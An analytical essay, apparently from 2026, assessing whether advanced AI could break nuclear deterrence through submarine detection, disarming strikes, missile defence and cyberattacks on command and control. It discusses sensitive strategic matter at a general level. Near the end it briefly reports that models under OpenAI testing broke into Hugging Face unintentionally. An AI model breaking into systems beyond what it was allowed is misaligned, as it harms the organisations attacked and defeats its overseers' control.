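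The US Navy gained a large advantage over the Soviet Navy during the Cold War. Soviet submarines heading for the Atlantic had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had laid underwater microphones. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that "we could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines. According to Winter-Levy, the historians of this episode, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, attribute the advantage partly to the Soviet Union's slowness to adapt. He added that the advantage was never enough for a disarming strike. It has also faded. A retired naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding Chinese submarines once a crisis began.

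#### What a search would take

Stefanick gives a worked example of how long the United States would take to find five submarines in a Russian or Chinese bastion of three million square kilometres. Each submarine patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the United States knows the boundaries of these areas and sends two attack submarines to each. The attack submarines move at 10 kilometres an hour and detect anything within 10 kilometres on either side, so each pair sweeps 9,600 square kilometres a day and needs about 63 days to cover its area once.

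If the targets stayed still, the hunters would find all of them in that time. Because they move, they can wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The usual formula for a random search is:

chance of finding one submarine = 1 − e^(−days ÷ 63)

The chance of finding each of the five reaches 95 per cent after about 180 days. The chance of finding all five is then 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. After 60 days, the hunters have about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five and a 28 per cent chance of having found just one or two.

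The same formula shows how much AI would have to improve the search. The hunters would need about 390 days for a 99 per cent chance of finding all five submarines. Searching ten times as fast would cut that to about 39 days, and searching a hundred times as fast would cut it to about four. These times are optimistic, because Stefanick's example assumes no false alarms, no missed contacts within range and no interference from the defender. The hunters would also have to follow each submarine they found until they had found the rest. Searching for American submarines would take roughly ten times as long, because their patrol areas are about ten times as large.

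An attacker could speed up the search with longer-range sensors or more hunters, and underwater drones might provide the extra hunters. But when a submarine moves out of one drone's range, another has to take over, and the drones can communicate only over short distances without revealing themselves. Stefanick calculates that placing one every 10 kilometres across 10 million square kilometres of ocean would require about 100,000 drones on station, and many more under repair or on their way. Pimpale thinks AI would make drones more autonomous, but that would not extend the distance over which they can communicate undetected.

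#### Longer-range sensors

Pimpale considers satellites more promising, since they could search an ocean even if the attacker didn't know where to start. Radar can sometimes detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, but wakes are weakest when a submarine travels slowly and deep. Some lasers can detect even a stationary submarine to a depth of about 200 metres, but not through cloud. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for a clear day, but neither method works under sea ice. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites can reliably search for and track slow, deep submarines in the open ocean.

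Magnetic sensors are limited by their short range. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the signal. Pimpale says a very sensitive Chinese detector announced in 2017 might work from 6 kilometres away, which would help to follow a submarine but not to search an ocean.

AI might combine these weak signals and notice patterns that people miss. But a network of sensors has to classify readings as submarine or noise many thousands or millions of times an hour. If it classified a million readings an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in a million, it would produce 24 false alarms a day. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more real submarines. AI can improve this trade-off without removing it, and the defender can make it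 worse by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

Experts disagree about whether better technology will favour submarines or the forces hunting them. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that improved sonar, data analysis and drones would favour the hunters. Stefanick thinks they will favour the submarines for at least the next 20 years, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast, and because the defending country can collect far more local data for training AI. Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics and found that only AI processing of passive sonar (sonar that listens without emitting sound) offers an improvement. Sanchez considers that improvement evolutionary, and thinks a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is "highly unlikely".

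Some forecasts are more dramatic. Asia Times reports a prediction that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and it describes Chinese articles about systems able to cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. It also cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute in London, who point out that this would require several layers of connected sensors and a lot of data on the sounds of particular submarines.

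Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may be right about ordinary progress, in which both sides improve together. In his own scenario, AI gives one side many extra years' worth of research, and he thinks that side could build a useful detection system in two to four years, faster than its rival could redesign its submarines. The studies by Stefanick and Sanchez do not rule this out, because neither covers what a superintelligence might invent. But extra research does not change how fast a magnetic field weakens with distance or whether a laser can pass through cloud, and Pimpale says that no known method is decisive alone.

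Pimpale names neutrino detection as one possible exception. Submarine reactors emit neutrinos, which pass through almost everything and which no shielding can block. A leading detector on land contains 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes that speculative quantum effects might allow a far smaller one, though he admits that nobody knows whether this is physically possible. The case for finding every submarine depends on either a breakthrough of this kind or a very large network of ordinary sensors that the rival fails to disrupt.

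### The chance of destroying everything

Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 per cent (0.99^100), so at least one launcher would probably survive.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
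| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Each additional kind of target further lowers the attacker's overall chance of success. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and a 77 per cent chance of destroying every submarine has about a 70 per cent chance of doing both, before counting the silos.

In practice the shots would tend to succeed or fail together, because the same satellites, software and assumptions would guide them all. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the tracking software has a hidden flaw, such as mistaking a new kind of decoy for a launcher. The attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is 80 per cent if the flaw exists and 99.99 per cent if it doesn't. The average is still 99 per cent, but the chance that none of the 100 launchers survives is 94 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the outcomes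 were independent. This is because nearly all the failures occur when the software is flawed, in which case about 20 launchers survive.

Shared errors therefore make complete success more likely for a given average success rate per weapon, but they also make failure much worse. They also limit how confident an attacker can be. A second warhead doesn't help if both are aimed at the same decoy, and if there is a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that would spoil the whole attack, improving the individual weapons cannot raise the chance of complete success above about 95 per cent.

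Deception is meant to create shared errors, and AI can help with that too. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that a defender could use AI to plan its deceptions well enough to cancel the attacker's gains in surveillance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his idea as AI acting as a "fog of war machine". Geist also suggests that some of these search problems may be too hard for any computer to solve, though Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. Even if computers can solve them, deception would still cause trouble for an attacker, who would have to know that it had seen through every trick, including any the defender had saved for a war.

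### Why nobody can rehearse the attack

An attacker could test many parts of such a strike by practising following its own submarines, checking its software's guesses about launchers against spies' reports, and firing missiles at dummy silos. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than one target in 1,000 takes about 3,000 consecutive trials without a miss. That many trials might be possible for software that identifies trucks, but not for a navy trying to destroy hostile submarines.

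Even a perfect peacetime record would be weak evidence against errors that affect many targets at once, because Russian and Chinese crews would behave differently in a crisis. They would disperse, fall silent and bring out decoys they had never used before. The attacker would also have to coordinate thousands of steps against forces all over the world without alerting the rival, and it could not rehearse realistically against the actual targets without appearing to start a war.

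An AI system could simulate the attack millions of times, but every run would depend on what the attacker already believed about the rival, so none would account for a hidden tunnel or submarine the attacker didn't know about. Leaders might trust the result anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes periods early in a technology's life when people think it works better than it does and become less likely to look for its errors. A government that trusted its simulations too much might launch a disarming strike that failed, which would be catastrophic for both countries and give the attacker no dominance.

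### Would a few surviving weapons be enough to deter?

All of this assumes that the attacker has to destroy all of the rival's nuclear forces. Strategists have disagreed for decades about whether that is true, and Winter-Levy described two schools of thought to 80,000 Hours.

Most academics who study nuclear weapons think the number that survive an attack hardly matters unless the attacker can be very confident of destroying them all. If AI allowed the United States to destroy 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. A single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escaped could be enough to do this. These academics consider trying to threaten a rival's deterrent pointless, and dangerous because it makes the rival more likely to fire early in a crisis.

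The second school favours damage limitation, which has long been American policy. Its supporters argue that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a government should reduce its losses if it can. They add that a country able to limit the damage can make more credible threats to escalate, even if it never attacks. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, found this fairly persuasive. She compared facing 300 nuclear weapons with facing the five left after an attacker destroyed 295.

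Pimpale's argument depends on something like the second view. He thinks a country might attack after locating most but not all of its rival's submarines, if it trusted its missile defence to intercept missiles from the rest. He also expects countries already at war, and authoritarian governments, to be more willing to accept losing a city or two. A small surviving force would deter such an attacker less than the first view implies.

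But supporters of damage limitation don't have to believe that the stronger side could dictate terms. A president who expected to lose two cities instead of 20 might take greater risks to defend an ally, but would be unlikely to sacrifice two cities to shut down a Chinese data centre. The attacker also could not be sure how many weapons would survive, because a shared error might leave 20 when it had planned for two. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that advanced AI will eventually overcome most deterrents, but concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep the outcome of a first strike too uncertain.

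The two schools agree that "unacceptable damage" has no fixed technical value. Winter-Levy said it depends on the stakes and on the leaders' psychology, neither of which anyone can measure in advance. A state worried about an AI-assisted attack would therefore keep more weapons than the minimum that should deter in theory. It would keep enough, in enough different places, that some would survive an attack even if its estimates were wrong by any plausible amount.

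## Could missile defence stop the weapons that survive?

A country that struck first and missed one submarine would need to stop that submarine's missiles. Pimpale doubts that any shield could stop an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal, even with help from AI. He thinks a shield against what survived a first strike, perhaps a few dozen missiles, is plausible after three to five years of construction.

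### Three chances to hit a missile

In the boost phase, a long-range missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes. Satellites can easily see the flame, and one hit can keep every warhead on board from reaching its target, though warheads may survive and fall short, perhaps in a populated area or an allied country. But the launch usually takes place deep inside enemy territory or far out at sea. *The "Golden Dome"*, an invited talk at a 2026 meeting of the American Physical Society, explains that interceptors on land, ships or aircraft can't reach the missile in time from a safe distance, which leaves interceptors already in orbit.

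In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. A single interceptor base can protect a huge area during this phase, but the missile has already released its warheads and any decoys. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

In the terminal phase, the atmosphere strips away the decoys, but the defender then has less than 30 seconds to act, and each battery protects only a small area.

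The United States has 44 midcourse interceptors, in Alaska and California, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of destroying a warhead at 55 per cent. Firing four at one warhead raises the chance to about 96 per cent if their failures are independent. At that rate, 11 warheads would use up all 44 interceptors, and one submarine can carry many more warheads. Russia has a local defence around Moscow, and China has not disclosed a nationwide system.

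Decoys help the attacker because they are light and cheap. If each of 50 warheads travels with nine convincing decoys, the defender faces 500 objects and needs ten times as many interceptors. Launching missiles together from one place also helps, because the salvo can exhaust the interceptors within reach.

AI could improve several parts of a defence. Current American interceptors carry kill vehicles that destroy warheads by ramming them. These vehicles date from the 1990s, rely heavily on software and are small enough to test cheaply. Pimpale expects future interceptors to carry dozens of light kill vehicles each. He also suggests firing laser pulses at suspicious objects, since a pulse would nudge a light decoy off course but barely move a warhead. He thinks a force of such interceptors could probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

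### The cost-exchange ratio

Money has limited missile defence as much as technology has. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker spends on additional weapons. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The ratio is 10 to 1, so the attacker can ruin the defender financially by building more missiles. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the ratio falls to 0.1 to 1, and the defender can afford to keep building.

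The price in this example falls a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would lower the interceptor's price to $1 million and the ratio only to 1 to 1.

The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. If the missile carries eight warheads and the defender fires four interceptors at each, the 32 interceptors cost $3.2 million, even at $100,000 apiece. The extra warheads would also cost the attacker something, but the defender no longer clearly has the advantage.

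A successful first strike would shift the costs in the defender's favour. If it destroys nine-tenths of the rival's missiles, the rival has to spend $10 million on ten missiles to be left with one. This is why Pimpale regards missile defence as the last layer of a disarming strike. Without the strike, the defence would have to keep up with everything the rival could build.

### Would AI make aerospace ten times cheaper?

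Pimpale's main evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales, legal and administrative work another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of the work in both categories is office work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including technicians' wages, materials, purchased parts and some engineering.

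If all the research and administration became free, the companies' costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require direct costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

Pimpale argues that purchased parts would get cheaper too, because their prices include the cost of the suppliers' engineering. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, because suppliers spread those costs over few sales.

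But a missile shield would need very large numbers of parts, so design would make up a smaller share of each one's price. If designing an interceptor costs $1 billion, halving that cost would save $5 million per interceptor in a run of 100, but only $5,000 in a run of 100,000. Mass production might make interceptors very cheap, but any country with good factories could achieve much of that saving, whether or not it led in AI.

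Pimpale also cites a 2021 study that ranked aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. Exposure means that AI can do some of the tasks that the industry's workers do. It doesn't measure how much cheaper the product would become.

His longer study forecasts the cost of the American midcourse interceptor in more detail. The interceptor costs about $70 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could make it for a quarter of that without AI, and he expects the cost to fall to about $3 million with AI. Each interceptor's silo costs another $21 million, mostly for materials and manual labour. AI-assisted research would do little to reduce those costs, so he suggests grouping interceptors in batteries. He considers production the largest technical uncertainty, because much of what factory engineers know has never been written down.

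### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national defence against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a project soon renamed Golden Dome. By September 2026 the immediate aim was much narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said that month that the priority was to stop an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on US leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems, and the second, due in 2035, will depend on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

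Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do what the president's order describes would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and aims. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) also quotes Guetlein's complaint that outside analysts "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out". The Pentagon has refused to give the CBO the briefings that would let it check.

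Most of the CBO's total would go on interceptors in orbit. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) reports that about $730 billion would buy enough of them to destroy about ten missiles. The plan includes 7,800 interceptor satellites and three midcourse sites with 60 interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. At four per warhead, those 180 midcourse interceptors could engage 45 warheads. The CBO warned that even this system "would not be impenetrable", particularly against a large-scale attack by Russia or China.

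Nobody has yet decided to build the orbital layer. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein told Congress that boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable (Defense One, 2026). Without those interceptors, the CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion.

Funding is also uncertain. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that congressional appropriators cut deeply into the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill in November. Minadeo (2026) reported the same week, in *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, that the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money already committed.

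### Why orbital interceptors need such numbers

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment nearly all interceptors are too far away to reach a given missile in time. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates how many a defence would need. The time available to reach a missile is its burn time minus the "release time", which the defender needs to notice the launch, judge it to be a threat and send an interceptor.

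Suppose the missile's engines burn for 190 seconds, roughly as long as a Chinese DF-31's do, and the release time is 30 seconds. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres a second has 160 seconds to reach its target and can cover 640 kilometres. It can therefore reach targets over an area of about 1.3 million square kilometres. A constellation that defends against launches as far north as northern China passes over about 350 million square kilometres, so about one interceptor in 270 is in range of any given launch.

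If a missile burns for only 100 seconds, an interceptor's reach shrinks to 280 kilometres, and only about one interceptor in 1,400 is in range. Stopping four such missiles launched together, with one shot at each, takes about 5,600 interceptors. This rough figure is consistent with the estimate by Stein and his co-authors that stopping even a handful of fast-burning North Korean missiles would take more than 5,000. They found that defending against China's densest silo field, which has 110 silos, would take several thousand interceptors on the most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands on less optimistic ones.

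AI could help by shortening the release time. Cutting it from 30 seconds to 15 would shrink the constellation by about a sixth for the 190-second missile and about a third for the 100-second one. But it would leave people no time to confirm the order, and the system might shoot at a peaceful space launch. A 2003 American Physical Society study assumed that cloud would keep satellites from seeing a missile until it had climbed to 7 kilometres, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Faster analysis alone would not shorten that wait, though better sensors might.

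Pimpale's plan uses 100,000 orbital interceptors. He estimates that it would cost $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. He assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, so each extra missile in a salvo would cost the defender $2 billion. No plausible missile costs that much, so a rival that could add missiles to the same salvo would spend far less than the defender. The plan works only if a first strike has already limited the salvo to about ten missiles, and a single full submarine carries 10 to 20.

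The $20 billion estimate depends on two very low prices that Pimpale assumes, $100,000 per interceptor and $100 per kilogram for launch. He hopes SpaceX's Starship rocket will make the launch price possible. Launching 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost $420 billion at the commercial price Stein and his co-authors give for SpaceX's current Falcon 9, about $4,200 per kilogram. They assume each interceptor costs $1.3 million and consider even that unrealistically cheap. Interceptors in such low orbits last only about five years, so the owner has to replace about a fifth of them every year.

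Launch capacity may be less of an obstacle for the United States than for anyone else. In Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. They consider whether the United States could use this lead to shut its rivals out of space, and whether dominance there could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do so but not to use it. The launch lead comes from SpaceX's rockets, so the United States would have it without AGI, and China would not gain it by leading in AI. Even so, launching 100,000 tonnes on Falcon 9 would take about 5,700 flights, or three a day for five years.

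Rivals could counter orbital interceptors in several ways. Stein and his co-authors cite a 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptors at about one-fortieth of their cost. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those weapons. Russia has already deployed lasers that can dazzle satellites, and US officials say it is developing a nuclear weapon to use in orbit. An attacker could also launch cheap unarmed rockets first to draw off the interceptors, then fire armed missiles through the gap.

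Pimpale replies that a rival hit by a first strike would have few working anti-satellite weapons and little ability to coordinate them. That may be right once the war has started, but the rival could act earlier, while the constellation was still being built.

### How many warheads would leak through?

Suppose 50 warheads survive the first strike and reach the midcourse phase. The defender fires four interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance of success. If the chances are independent:

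chance that one warhead gets through = 0.4^4 = 2.56 per cent

average number that get through = 50 × 0.0256 = 1.3

The chance that none gets through is only about 27 per cent. A defender who wanted better odds could fire more interceptors.

As in a disarming strike, though, the failures may not be independent, because all the interceptors depend on the same radars, satellites and software. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole system fails and all 50 warheads land. The average number that land is then 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 50, or about 6.

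| Interceptors per warhead | Average number landing if the system works | Average with a 10% chance that it is fooled | Chance that none lands, with the same 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 6 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5 | 90% |

Firing ten interceptors at each warhead instead of four nearly eliminates ordinary misses but hardly changes the average, because almost all of the remaining danger comes from the shared failure. To reduce that danger, the defender would need a second layer that works differently, such as boost-phase interceptors that strike before the missile releases decoys.

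### Iran's attack on Israel

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel to support his claims about missile defence. He writes that Iran launched 300 missiles and that superior Israeli, American and allied defences intercepted "99%" of them.

The attack was much easier to stop than a nuclear retaliation would be. About half of the 300 weapons were slow drones, which aircraft can chase and shoot down over several hours. The ballistic missiles had a far shorter range than those Russia or China would fire at the United States, so they arrived more slowly. Israel is also small enough for a few batteries to cover. Pimpale notes that such regional defences have worked well in combat, but each protects a limited area, and the United States is more than 400 times as large as Israel.

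A success rate of 99 per cent is excellent against conventional explosives, but if all 300 weapons had been nuclear, three would have got through on average, and the chance of stopping every one would have been about 5 per cent. Against 50 warheads, the same rate gives a 61 per cent chance of stopping them all. The Israeli case shows that a technologically superior defender can defeat a large conventional attack, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument about ordinary wars more than his argument about nuclear deterrents.

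### Going around the shield

A rival that expects its ballistic missiles to fail can use other weapons. Russia says its Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone about 25 metres long, can travel at up to 100 knots and explode off the coast of an enemy city. A submarine could launch it, or it could wait on the seabed. Interceptors based in space or in silos could not stop it.

Pimpale considers Poseidon a minor threat. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works, and it can reach only coastal targets. A first strike would probably destroy most of the submarines that carry it. He suggests that the defender could surround important ports with active sonar and intercept the drones with ordinary torpedoes. But if Poseidon really travels at 100 knots, it would outrun most torpedoes, so the defender would have to place weapons ahead of each drone. The defender would also have to pay for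 a second defence system, along a very long coastline, to counter a few weapons.

Other weapons make defence harder in different ways. Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on an ordinary missile, then manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere on a hard-to-predict path. They are heavy, so a Russian Sarmat missile can carry only three of them instead of 16 ordinary warheads. Interceptors in orbit could also still hit the missile during its boost phase. Cruise missiles fly low and are too slow to get past good air defences easily, but Russia is developing one, Burevestnik, with a nuclear engine and in theory unlimited range. Sarmat is also meant to be able to reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding much of the American radar and interceptor network.

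Pimpale proposes a counter to each of these weapons, and some of the counters are convincing. But the defender has to make all of them work at once, because the rival needs only one route that the defence doesn't cover.

### Thousands of interceptors for each missile

Aschenbrenner's strongest reply to arguments about cost is that they assume today's economy. If AI solves robotics, he writes, robot factories could produce "thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile". Whether the economy would grow enough to pay for them is a separate question, but production on that scale would overcome some of these difficulties. A defender with enough ground-based kill vehicles could shoot at every object in space without having to tell warheads from decoys. It could also put batteries around every city and sonar outside every port.

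Building many more interceptors would help less in orbit, where thousands per missile is close to the minimum needed. With 4,000 orbital interceptors for each missile, a defender would have about 15 shots at a missile that burned for 190 seconds, but only about three if it burned for 100. A rival can therefore undo much of a huge expansion by redesigning its rockets to have shorter burn times. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that the Soviet Union could build missiles with 100-second burn times if it accepted smaller payloads.

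Adding interceptors also would not fix a flaw that they all shared. In the leakage example, a defender with unlimited interceptors would still face a 10 per cent chance that all 50 warheads landed. Superintelligent designers might find the flaw first, but they could not test the shield against decoys that the rival had never flown.

The factories would also need time. Pimpale allows three to five years for construction and concedes that nobody could disguise a deployment of this size. The rival could see the interceptors going up and would have strong reasons to add warheads, speed up its rockets or start shooting down satellites before the shield was finished.

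## Could a cyberattack stop a nuclear-armed state from retaliating?

An attacker that couldn't destroy every missile or intercept the rest might try to stop the order to fire them. A cyberattack can reach places that warheads can't, and AI is already good at finding the software flaws that such an attack would exploit.

The weapons themselves are poor targets for hackers. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that American nuclear weapons aren't connected to any network. They think an AI might have a better chance against the systems that transmit launch orders.

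### What command and control has to do

A state under nuclear attack has to detect the attack, decide what to do and transmit orders to its forces.

Satellites first detect the heat of a missile launch. Ground radars then track the missile, and other sensors can confirm a nuclear explosion. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early warning is already partly automated, and that the United States has to work out how to add AI as it modernises the system.

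Leaders then have to judge whether the warning is genuine. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so leaders may have only a few minutes to decide. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch.

Finally, the order has to reach the crews in a form they can recognise as genuine. Submarine crews are the hardest to reach because the seawater that hides them also impedes communication.

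Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American network contains more than 150 systems. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, estimates that it contains more than 250. The network's procedures also matter, because crews may have instructions for what to do when the equipment fails. If crews must hold fire until an order arrives, an attacker only has to block the order, but if they may fire when no order comes, blocking it could cause the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent.

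### Preventing retaliation, delaying it or creating doubt

The claim that a cyberattack could defeat a nuclear deterrent can mean that the attack might prevent retaliation, delay it while other attacks proceed, or make leaders doubt their warning systems.

The boldest claim is that a cyberattack could prevent retaliation. The Modern War Institute discusses the possibility that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable enemy command systems. Jim Mitre of RAND also used the phrase "wonder weapon" when he described a possible "splendid first cyber strike" to the US Senate in March 2025. But in the testimony that The Washington Times (2025) quotes, this strike disables the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyberattack, and a country without that ability could still fire its missiles.

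To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to block every channel that could carry a launch order, and keep it blocked for as long as any weapons survived. A submarine that receives its order three weeks late can still destroy cities. Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance each day of keeping all the channels blocked. If the days are independent, its chance of keeping them blocked for 30 days is about 74 per cent (0.99^30). The rival's engineers would be working on repairs the whole time.

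Delaying retaliation requires much less, and Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack could give the attacker time for other operations. How useful the delay would be depends on the target. Half an hour could be enough against silos, because the attacker's warheads would land before the rival's missiles left. An hour or two might let the attacker hit mobile launchers still in their garrisons. A few hours would achieve almost nothing against submarines already on patrol, because even a search a hundred times as fast as the one in Stefanick's example would take days.

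An attacker would need only a delay of this kind to suppress launch on warning, as Pimpale requires. A state that relies on firing before the enemy's warheads land has to detect the attack, decide to launch and transmit the order within minutes, so it could lose its silos if any of these steps failed briefly.

Doubt is easier still to create, because the attacker doesn't have to control anything. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, wrongly reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction. A cyberattacker would want an officer to make the same judgement about a real attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that AI might make warning systems easier to fool. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones, and an adversary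 might feed it false signals. The Modern War Institute also imagines fake images in satellite feeds and convincing impersonations of people in the chain of command.

False information can prompt armed forces to act even when nobody intends it to. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept the ship.

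An attacker can't control how leaders respond when they doubt a warning. They might wait for better evidence, as the attacker hopes, or they might fire while they still can. The doubt also ends when the first warheads explode, so it could keep leaders from launching missiles on warning, but it would not stop a submarine from retaliating the next day.

### Backup channels and backup orders

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and says the networks involved almost certainly have exploitable flaws. But he also thinks they are probably among the best protected that any state has. Governments use separate systems that run on different frequencies and software, and some parts may not be digital. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

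If a state has four independent channels for sending an order and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the attacker will block all four only about 66 per cent of the time. A flaw shared by all four would improve the attacker's odds. It therefore matters that the channels run different software, and an old analogue radio may be worth keeping beside a newer digital one.

Britain has a backup that doesn't depend on working communications. Each of its missile submarines carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. Because it is on paper, a cyberattack can't alter it, and an attacker can't know what it says.

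Russia's backup is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which it reportedly still maintains. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, though people often describe it as a machine that would launch the missiles by itself. In most accounts, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Cutting off the General Staff could therefore help trigger retaliation.

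North Korea made a similar threat publicly in 2022, when it said that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

Other states could adopt such measures if they came to fear a cyberattack. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might give more people the authority to launch. They also describe a system that would fire automatically unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals, so cutting communications would set it off. They call these strategies extraordinarily dangerous because such changes make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

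Automation also gives hackers something new to attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) warns that an intruder might trigger an automated launch system to start a war between its enemies, or disable the system to prevent retaliation. A state that replaced its officers with software would remove one of the obstacles that make retaliation so hard to prevent. Relying on a letter or a trusted commander avoids this problem but leaves the decision to someone who may be badly informed.

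### The risks of getting in early

Winter-Levy said that an operation would probably need persistent access, which means breaking into these networks before the war starts and staying hidden. If the victim found the intruder, it would learn which flaw to repair, and it might also conclude that an attack was about to begin, because a spy who is only reading messages may look the same as one preparing to block them. The victim could then disperse its forces or put its missiles on higher alert.

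Disabling the warning system carries a similar risk. A government that lost contact with several satellites at once during a crisis would have good reason to suspect an attack, and might launch its weapons in response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that fear of fast, AI-driven warfare could push more states towards launch on warning and towards delegating launch authority in advance. An attacker known to have superhuman hackers would increase that fear even before it attacked.

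The attacker also cannot test its method properly. As with a disarming strike, a rehearsal against the real target could look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to practise on a copy. Winter-Levy pointed out that the copy would only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

### What AI hackers did in 2026

AI's hacking ability grew quickly in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had intended them to (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical"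 level of cyber capability, and it planned to limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

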